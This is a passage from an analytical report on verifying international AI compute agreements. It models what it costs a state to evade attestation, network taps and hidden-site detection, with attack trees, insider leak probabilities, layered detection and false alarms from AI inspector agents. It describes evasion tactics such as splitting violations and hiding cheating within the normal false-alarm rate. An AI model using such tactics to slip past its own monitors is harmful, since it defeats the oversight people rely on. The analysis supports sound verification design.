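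An inspected state could use the same power to get other things it needs, such as by ordering companies to hand over chips or lend it their engineers. RAND's analysis mostly concerns foreign attackers, but it warns that organisations will find it much harder to protect their models in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home. That warning applies to AI agreements because the inspected state is always acting in its own country.

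A state that seizes resources instead of buying them still bears a cost. If a government takes 100,000 chips worth $3 billion from a company, it pays no cash, but the country loses whatever the company would have done with them. Employees who see the chips leave may also talk, so seizing chips can save the government money but raise the detection probability.

How much an overestimate of cost matters depends on what the verifier uses the figure for. Suppose the state in the earlier example already owns tools that account for 60 per cent of the $270 million. It then has to spend only $108 million, and its break-even point moves from 32.4 to 33.0 per cent, which hardly matters. But if the treaty accepts only devices that cost at least $200 million to evade, a verifier using market prices would accept the device even though this state could evade it for $108 million.

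### The case for keeping cost

The decision rule treats a state as one actor with a single budget. In practice, one agency has to pay for the evasion, while a different ministry may benefit. MPR News' *Secret budget cited 4,000 NSA leaks* (2013) reports a total US intelligence budget of $52.6 billion for 2013. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agency Budgets Revealed in Washington Post* lists only about $2.6 billion of that as proposed for covert action. The NSA's main programme had $1.02 billion for cyber operations, and about a third of that went on defence.

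Spread over two years, $270 million is $135 million a year, about a fifth of GENIE's budget. An agency head asked to find that much would have to give up other operations, and might refuse even if the violation were worth $10 billion to the country. The government could give the agency more money, but the request would then pass through more offices, and more people would learn of it.

States fund their top priorities, so cost may limit how often a state tries more than whether it tries. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A device that only an OC5 operation can defeat will therefore face far fewer attempts. If each attempt independently had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 87 per cent with 100 attempts and about 10 per cent with five.

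The cost of evasion also excludes smaller states. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so $270 million would take between a third and two-thirds of its annual cyber budget. The same amount is about 7 per cent of the $3.7 billion or more that the US Defense Department allocated to cyber operations in 2020. Comparing the cost with each state's military budget, as the nuclear method does, shows the same contrast. If dozens of states join an agreement and only five could afford to defeat its devices, the verifier can concentrate its inspectors on those five.

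A small budget does not rule out every method of evasion. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated espionage through people, such as bribery and extortion, as highly feasible at every level from OC1 to OC5. A poor state might also be able to afford a stolen exploit, like the ones Peter Williams sold.

The strongest reason to keep cost as a measure is that some inputs are scarce even for a rich state. In 2011 the GENIE programme had implants in 68,975 machines but made full use of only 8,448 of them, about 12 per cent, because its staff of 1,870 could not operate more. Extra money would have helped only as fast as the agency could recruit and train operators.

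### Time and expertise

RAND describes an OC5 operation as requiring 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Its report cites an FBI director who implied that more than 175,000 hackers work for China. If one in a hundred of them were good enough, China would have 1,750 such people and could run only one operation of that size at a time, whatever its budget.

But expertise can become less scarce. By 2013 the NSA had introduced an automated system that could manage "potentially millions of implants", so the shortage of operators that limited GENIE in 2011 may have been temporary. XBOW's Chrome exploit suggests that AI may also be easing the shortage of experts who find flaws. Estimates of the cost to evade therefore need a date, whether they are in expert-hours or dollars.

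Delay can deter a state by reducing what the violation is worth. Suppose V halves with every year of delay because rivals catch up, while L stays at $20 billion. After one year V is $5 billion, and the break-even detection probability falls from 33.3 per cent to 5/25, or 20 per cent. After two years the probability is 11.1 per cent. Without any delay, evasion would have to cost $4 billion to lower the probability to 20 per cent. A device that takes a year longer to defeat can therefore protect an agreement better than one that costs $270 million more to defeat.

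V may not fall at all if the agreement has stopped everyone else's AI development, and waiting can even make a violation easier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, about four and a half years of progress would cancel out the 100-fold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart suggest. An agreement that also restricted research would slow this progress, though probably not stop it.

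RAND's levels list people, time and money separately but rank them together on one scale, so a state with plenty of money and few experts does not fit any level. The maker of a monitoring device could instead report how much new spending, how many months and how many specialists an attack would need, and how many people would have to know about it. A red team could measure the months and the specialists' hours directly, and the verifier would not have to guess what a state pays its staff.

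Such ratings are harder to compare, however. One device might take two years and 20 specialists to defeat, and another six months and 200. Which is better depends on whether the state is short of time or of specialists. An analyst who combined the figures into a single score would face the same problem with weights as the nuclear engineers. A state can also exchange one input for another, for example by hiring more people to finish sooner. The rating should therefore give the most plausible combinations of inputs, because the separate minimums might together describe an attack nobody could carry out.

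### Counting the people who know

People who can keep a secret differ from the other inputs because each one adds to the chance of detection as well as to the cost. The number of accomplices therefore matters to a whistleblower programme, as Baker and colleagues point out, and so does their loyalty. Suppose N people know about a violation for t years, and each has a chance r per year of exposing it, independently of the others. As with random sampling, the chance that at least one of them does so is

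1 − (1 − r)^(Nt).

We can estimate the number of people from the work involved. In the earlier example, opening 100,000 chips with separate keys took about 417 person-years. A three-year OC5 operation with 1,000 people takes 3,000 person-years. The table assumes that everyone involved understands what the work is for.

| Yearly chance that one person exposes the violation (r) | 417 person-years | 3,000 person-years |
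|---|---|---|
| 0.0025% | 1% | 7% |
| 0.01% | 4% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 34% | 95% |

At the highest of these rates, the chip-opening operation has a 34 per cent chance of exposure, just above the break-even point of 33.3 per cent, beyond which the violation is no longer worthwhile. The labour costs $200 million, which lowers the break-even point by only 0.7 percentage points. The risk that a technician will reveal the operation is therefore a much greater deterrent than the cost of the labour.

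The count alone does not give a detection probability, because the result depends so heavily on r. An OC5 operation is almost certain to be exposed at 0.1 per cent, while at 0.01 per cent the state would probably take the risk. Nobody has good data for r. MPR News reported that the secret US budget referred to about 4,000 possible insider cases at the NSA, which had a classified workforce of nearly 40,000. If every case had been a real leak within a single year, r would have been 10 per cent. Steven Aftergood, a specialist in government secrecy, found it hard to believe that one employee in ten was a possible threat, and suggested that many cases came from minor breaches of procedure. If only one person in the 40,000 had exposed a major secret that year, r would have been 0.0025 per cent, or 4,000 times lower. (The budget itself became public through one contractor, Edward Snowden.)

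Even a good estimate for the NSA might not apply elsewhere. Its staff had passed security checks and faced prison for leaking. An engineer moved from a company into a secret AI project might be less loyal, or more afraid. A verifier could offer whistleblowers rewards and safe passage to try to raise r, and the inspected state would try to lower it. Each person's chance of leaking may not be independent either, since one arrest could silence everyone else.

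A state can lower the chance of exposure by limiting how much each person on a project knows. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat this compartmentalisation as the central principle for keeping ideas secret. If only 100 of the 1,000 people in an OC5 operation could recognise the violation, the chance of exposure at the 0.1 per cent rate would fall from 95 to 26 per cent. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also expect researchers to be less productive under strict rules about who may know and say what. The project may therefore take longer, which would give the people who do know more years in which to talk.

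The count is still useful when r is unknown. As long as the chance of exposure is small, doubling the number of people who must know about a violation for a given time roughly doubles the chance that it leaks, whatever r is. A verifier could therefore rank two device designs by how many informed people it would take to defeat each, if both groups would be equally loyal. But it could not tell from that ranking whether either design would deter the state.

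## Combining costs and probabilities across layers

An agreement would probably use several verification layers at once, and an inspected state might have several ways around them. To rate the whole regime, an official has to combine the ratings of its layers, and costs and probabilities combine by different rules.

### Adding costs and choosing routes

If a state must defeat several layers to carry out a violation, its total cost is the sum of the costs of defeating each one. If it can choose between routes, its minimum cost is that of the cheapest route. Analysts use these two rules for attack trees, which are diagrams that break an attack into steps.

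Suppose a treaty monitors 100,000 declared chips through attestation and network taps. A state that wants to misuse those chips must defeat both. It could instead put undeclared chips in a hidden site, which avoids both but costs $1.5 billion more than an ordinary data centre (an invented figure).

| | Paid once | Per chip | Total for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeating attestation | $20 million | $500 | $70 million |
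| Defeating the network taps | $100 million | $1,000 | $200 million |
| Defeating both | $120 million | $1,500 | $270 million |
| Hidden site | | | $1.5 billion extra |

With A for attestation, T for the taps and H for the hidden site, the minimum cost of evading the regime is

min(A + T, H) = min($70 million + $200 million, $1.5 billion) = $270 million.

This is the $270 million used earlier to test how cost affects a state's decision. If the verifier doubled the extra cost of a hidden site to $3 billion, the minimum would still be $270 million. A better enclosure for the taps that raised the cost of defeating them from $1,000 to $5,000 a chip would increase the minimum to $670 million. Better devices stop helping once the total cost of defeating them passes $1.5 billion, because a hidden site is then cheaper.

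The matching rule for probabilities, described near the start and taken from Baker and colleagues, is that a violator picks the verification task with the lowest chance of detection. They note an exception for small violations that add up, such as small amounts of unaccounted-for computing in both declared and undeclared data centres.

Suppose a state could cheat in four places, and the verifier has a 60 per cent chance of catching a full-sized violation at any one of them. The state could instead split the violation equally among all four. If the verifier has a 10 per cent chance of catching each smaller violation, the combined risk of detection is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, so splitting helps the state. If that chance is 25 per cent, the combined risk rises to 68 per cent, and the state is more likely to be caught than if it had cheated in one place. It would also have to pay the fixed costs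 of all four routes. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each task below the overall limit, for instance at half. That would reduce the room for splitting, but inspectors would have to look for smaller violations.

### Tools that defeat more than one layer

Adding the costs overstates the total if some work serves both attacks. If $30 million of tools are useful against both attestation and the taps, the state buys them once, and the total cost falls from $270 million to $240 million.

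Subtracting the overlap works here because the tools are already part of the cheapest attack on each layer. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) gives an example where the shared tool is not part of either cheapest attack. An intruder has to get past a turnstile and then a door, which cost at least $30 and $80 to defeat separately, for a total of $110. A forged badge costs $100 and works on both, so the true minimum is $100. An analyst who priced each barrier separately would miss the badge, because it is the more expensive option at both.

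Their solution is to keep a cost for every combination of barriers. For the office, these costs are $0 for neither barrier, $30 for the turnstile alone, $80 for the door alone and $100 for both. The corresponding costs for the treaty regime would be $0, $70 million, $200 million and $240 million. Two layers require only four costs, but six layers require 64. A verifier could ask a red team to estimate the costs of the important combinations directly, by attacking a complete installation as well as each device.

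Exact calculation gets harder if the attack may also fail. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga found methods for trees that have either shared steps or steps that may fail, but left trees with both as an open problem in 2023. An AI verification regime is likely to have both kinds of step.

A long list of layers can be much weaker than it looks if an attacker can use the same tools against all of them. Suppose ten layers each cost $5 million to defeat, but $4.5 million of each sum pays for the same tools. Defeating all ten then costs $9.5 million, not $50 million. The forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* also argues, without figures, that a sufficiently capable attacker may get past any number of weaker layers with very little extra effort, so one highly secure layer could be preferable.

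### Multiplying the chances of a miss

Now suppose that the state leaves both devices alone and hopes the verifier overlooks the violation, perhaps because inspectors examine only a sample of the records. The taps miss 30 per cent of such violations, and attestation misses 40 per cent. If the layers are independent, both miss

0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12 per cent.

If the layers are fully dependent, attestation misses every violation that the taps miss. The regime then misses 30 per cent of violations, as it would with the taps alone. In general, the share of violations the regime misses is 0.3 times the chance that attestation misses a violation the taps have missed. That chance is 40 per cent under independence and 100 per cent under full dependence. If it is 70 per cent, the regime misses 21 per cent of violations.

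Independence between layers is a poor default assumption, though a convenient one. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, discuss two versions of a program that each fail once in a thousand uses. If they failed independently, they would fail together once in a million uses. Littlewood and Strigini call such claims hard to justify and rarely, if ever, correct. In experiments, the failures of separately written programs were quite strongly correlated, although using several versions was still much more reliable on average than using one.

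They expect the same models to apply to security, where the common cause of failure may be as simple as a shared component. For example, if a building's alarms and cameras share a power supply, one outage can disable them all. Taps and attestation would have a similar weakness if the same software analyzed their records.

More layers can also create new risks. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) describes a machine controlled through three encrypted channels. An attacker must break two of them to send it false commands but only one to read its messages. Each monitoring device added to an AI data centre could similarly be another place for secrets to leak. If each of three devices had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking a model, the chance of a leak would be 14 per cent, and the model's owner might reasonably refuse the third device.

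### When the estimates are wrong

Cost estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, as the cryptographic cases showed. The table changes one cost at a time and leaves out the shared tools. The last column gives the break-even detection probability for the state in the earlier example, which has $10 billion to gain and $20 billion to lose.

| True cost | Through declared chips | Through a hidden site | Minimum | Break-even detection |
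|---|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated | $270 million | $1.5 billion | $270 million | 32.4% |
| Attestation, a tenth | $207 million | $1.5 billion | $207 million | 32.6% |
| Attestation, ten times | $900 million | $1.5 billion | $900 million | 30.3% |
| Taps, a tenth | $90 million | $1.5 billion | $90 million | 33.0% |
| Taps, ten times | $2.07 billion | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 28.3% |
| Hidden site, a tenth | $270 million | $150 million | $150 million | 32.8% |
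| Hidden site, ten times | $270 million | $15 billion | $270 million | 32.4% |

The rankings are sensitive to errors in the cost estimates. Attestation becomes more expensive to defeat than the taps if its true cost is ten times the estimate, or if the true cost of defeating the taps is a tenth of its estimate. In two other cases, the hidden site becomes the cheapest way to evade verification, and a verifier that had spent its budget on better devices would have strengthened the wrong part of the regime.

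The large state's decision hardly changes, because its break-even point stays between 28.3 and 33.0 per cent. The cost of evasion would matter more to a company with $300 million to gain, nothing else to lose and no fear of detection once it has evaded the checks. It would go ahead if evasion cost $270 million, but not if it cost $900 million or $1.5 billion.

A probability of 60 per cent cannot be ten times higher, so we can apply a comparable error by changing the odds by a factor of ten. The taps catch 70 per cent of violations, or odds of 7 to 3, and a tenth of those odds corresponds to a probability of 19 per cent. The same error reduces attestation from 60 to 13 per cent. If only one estimate is that far off, two independent layers still catch 68 or 74 per cent of violations, depending on which estimate is wrong, and the state is deterred as long as it cannot defeat them. If both are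 that far off, the layers catch only 30 per cent, and the state would violate without spending anything on evasion. As with costs, the error can also reverse the ranking of the two devices.

Dependence between layers weakens a combined detection probability much more than a combined cost. Six layers that each cost $100 million to defeat cost $600 million in total if the attacks share nothing, and $100 million if one set of tools defeats them all, a sixfold difference. If each layer misses 40 per cent of violations, the chance that all six miss a violation is 0.4 per cent (0.4⁶) when they are independent and 40 per cent when they fail together, a difference of about 100 times. An official who is unsure how closely the layers are connected should therefore trust the combined cost more than the combined probability.

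Which measure is safer when the basic estimates are wrong depends on the violator. For a large state, detection probability is the safer guide to its decision if the probability reflects what the state can afford to spend, because an error in the estimated cost of evasion matters little next to a $10 billion prize. But that probability may be a guess. Littlewood and Strigini accept that statistical extrapolation is close to impossible for one-off attacks by hostile governments. They defend using probabilities mainly for comparisons that hold over a wide range of values, such as which of two designs is better.

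### Layers without a price

Whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies are better treated as extra chances of detection than as part of the cost to evade. An official who added the price of bribing every accomplice to the $270 million would get an unreliable total, because some accomplices might talk despite a bribe and others would stay silent without one.

Whistleblower programmes have an advantage under the minimum rule, which rates a regime by the route where detection is least likely, because a whistleblower can report a hidden site as well as a tampered chip. Suppose the chance of detection is 10 per cent on the route through declared chips and 40 per cent at a hidden site, so the regime's rating is 10 per cent. If better satellites raise the second figure to 70 per cent, the rating stays at 10. A whistleblower programme with an independent 20 per cent chance of exposing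 either violation would raise the original figures to 28 and 52 per cent, and the rating to 28.

People-based layers may also be strongest when a state defeats the devices, because the tampering gives a whistleblower programme more people who could expose it. If the costs per chip in the worked regime are all labour at $250 an hour, tampering with 100,000 chips takes 600,000 hours, or just over 310 person-years. The chance that someone exposes the operation is 3 per cent if the yearly leak rate for each informed person is 0.01 per cent, and 27 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent.

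Littlewood and Strigini describe this as a design goal. Designers who only keep their layers separate can at best achieve independent failures, but if they know how each layer fails, they can in principle do better by choosing others that are especially strong against whatever is likely to get through. However, a violation that needs few people escapes this combination, which is why Baker and colleagues think people-based layers are unlikely to be robust against small-scale AI deployment.

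Intelligence is also difficult to combine with other layers because, as Baker and colleagues note, third parties find it harder to verify, and an agency may refuse to reveal how it knows something. If an agency has a 30 per cent chance of discovering a violation but can convince other governments only half the time, the chance of a discovery that leads to joint sanctions is 15 per cent. How well interviews work depends on how well accomplices can lie. Trials could measure this to some extent, but volunteers have much less to lose than people in a real programme.

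### False alarms

The 12 per cent figure for two independent layers assumes the verifier acts when either raises an alarm. But layers also raise alarms about states that have done nothing wrong. Suppose in a year attestation has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm and the taps have a 5 per cent chance, again independently.

| The verifier acts if | Violations missed | Chance of accusing an honest state in a year |
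|---|---|---|
| Either layer raises an alarm | 12% | 14.5% |
| Both layers raise an alarm | 58% | 0.5% |

Acting only when both layers raise an alarm catches fewer violations than relying on either layer alone. But acting on every alarm can punish a compliant state, and a state that expects punishment anyway has less reason to comply. If each false alarm brought the full $20 billion penalty, the detection probability needed to deter the state in the earlier example would rise from 33 to 43 per cent, even with free evasion.

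*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that network taps record fingerprints of a data centre's traffic, and that the verifier then has random samples recomputed and checked. In the LessWrong version, Cankaya argues that sampling has to catch a hidden violator only once, and calculates that if 0.1 per cent of workloads are forbidden, 3,000 checks have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

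One commenter doubted that this would work with "inspector agents", AI programs that read the sampled records and judge whether they break the rules. The commenter's concern was that such agents would probably flag a lot of innocent work, and a cheat could then persuade the verifier to disregard the agents. Another commenter added that a violator could cheat without avoiding the samples, by keeping its cheating within the normal rate of alarms and waiting for the verifier to get used to dismissing those alarms.

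The seriousness of the objection depends on the false-alarm rate. Suppose the verifier makes 3,000 checks a day, 0.1 per cent of the work checked is forbidden, and the agents flag all of it along with 1 per cent of the innocent work. On an average day there will be three real alarms and about 30 false ones. The number of false alarms typically varies by five or six from day to day, so three more would not stand out. If the verifier knows the false-alarm rate exactly, it must count alarms for a little over five weeks to detect the excess reliably. If it knows only that the rate is between 0.9 and 1.1 per cent, the excess could stay within that uncertainty however long it counts.

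Investigating individual alarms works better than counting them. One alarm in 11 is real, so a verifier that investigates 32 at random, about one day's alarms, has a 95 per cent chance of finding a violation. Cankaya's argument still holds if the verifier can settle each case conclusively, but the verifier has to pay for dozens of investigations to be confident of one detection. The post accepts that technical faults give violators an excuse and that the parties need an agreed procedure for establishing whether the cause was error or malice, but it does not design one.

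Baker and colleagues list possible steps, from asking for clarification and conducting focused investigations to demanding more intrusive checks, temporary pauses or partial penalties. Each step is more costly than the one before and more likely to escalate the dispute. An inspected state could also trigger harmless alarms on purpose to exhaust the verifier's patience.

Rules about what a model is used for would produce many more disputed alarms than a list of approved models, which can be checked without judgement. The commenter who raised the objection contrasted inspector agents with such a list or a fixed limit on computation. A detection probability can be misleading without the false-alarm rate, since a detector that flagged everything would never miss a violation.

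### Detection at several stated budgets

A single cost or probability would leave out most of this. The verifier could instead publish the detection probability at several budgets, D(b) in the notation used at the start. Gashi and colleagues do something similar when they measure how much effort an attacker needs to reach a given probability of success.

Their example shows why estimating the effort needed for a single probability of success is not enough. If all three channels share a key, finding it breaks them all, whereas if each has its own, the attacker needs to find two. If every possible key is equally likely, as they assume, separate keys multiply the effort needed for a 1 per cent chance of success by about six, but only double it for a 10 per cent chance and make no difference for a 50 per cent chance. They also warn that separate keys won't remedy a substantial weakness in the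 encryption itself.

For the regime with 100,000 declared chips, the table could look like this. In the pessimistic column, the devices miss the same violations, the attacks share $30 million of tools, and each person who helps tamper with the chips has a 0.01 per cent chance a year of exposing the work. In the optimistic column, the devices miss violations independently, the attacks share no tools, and each person's chance of exposing the work is 0.1 per cent a year. In both columns, a device the state has defeated raises no alarm.

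| The state can spend | Detection, pessimistic | Detection, optimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 88% |
| $100 million | 70% | 73% |
| $200 million | 61% | 68% |
| $250 million | 3% | 68% |
| $1 billion | 3% | 27% |

The two columns are furthest apart at $250 million, almost entirely because of the shared tools. A verifier that can fund one more study should use it to find out whether those tools exist. Even in the optimistic column, the state in the earlier example would violate once it could defeat both devices, so for that state the regime depends on keeping the cost of defeating them above what its agencies can spend.

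A further row for $2 billion would cover a state that can afford a hidden site. If that site had a 20 per cent chance of detection, the optimistic figure would fall from 27 to 20 per cent. Better detection of hidden sites would then improve the regime against the richest states, but the minimum cost would not reflect this because it would stay at $270 million.

Readers can only check or update such a table if the verifier states what lies behind it:

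- the size of the violation and the deadline for discovering it, such as 100,000 chips and the end of the training run
- the date of each cost estimate, which AI tools the attackers used, and how much of the cost is fixed and how much is paid per chip
- which layers share components, software or staff, and whether anyone has tested an attack on several of them at once
- the false-alarm rate, and what the verifier does after an alarm
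- how much the verifier itself is assumed to spend on inspections
- whether each figure comes from a trial, a published attack or someone's judgement.

The split between fixed costs and costs per chip is especially useful when methods improve. If better AI tools cut the fixed costs in the worked regime to a tenth, defeating both devices would cost $162 million in the optimistic case. The probability of detection at $200 million would fall from 68 to 27 per cent in that case and from 61 to 3 per cent in the pessimistic case. The probabilities at $100 million would stay the same.
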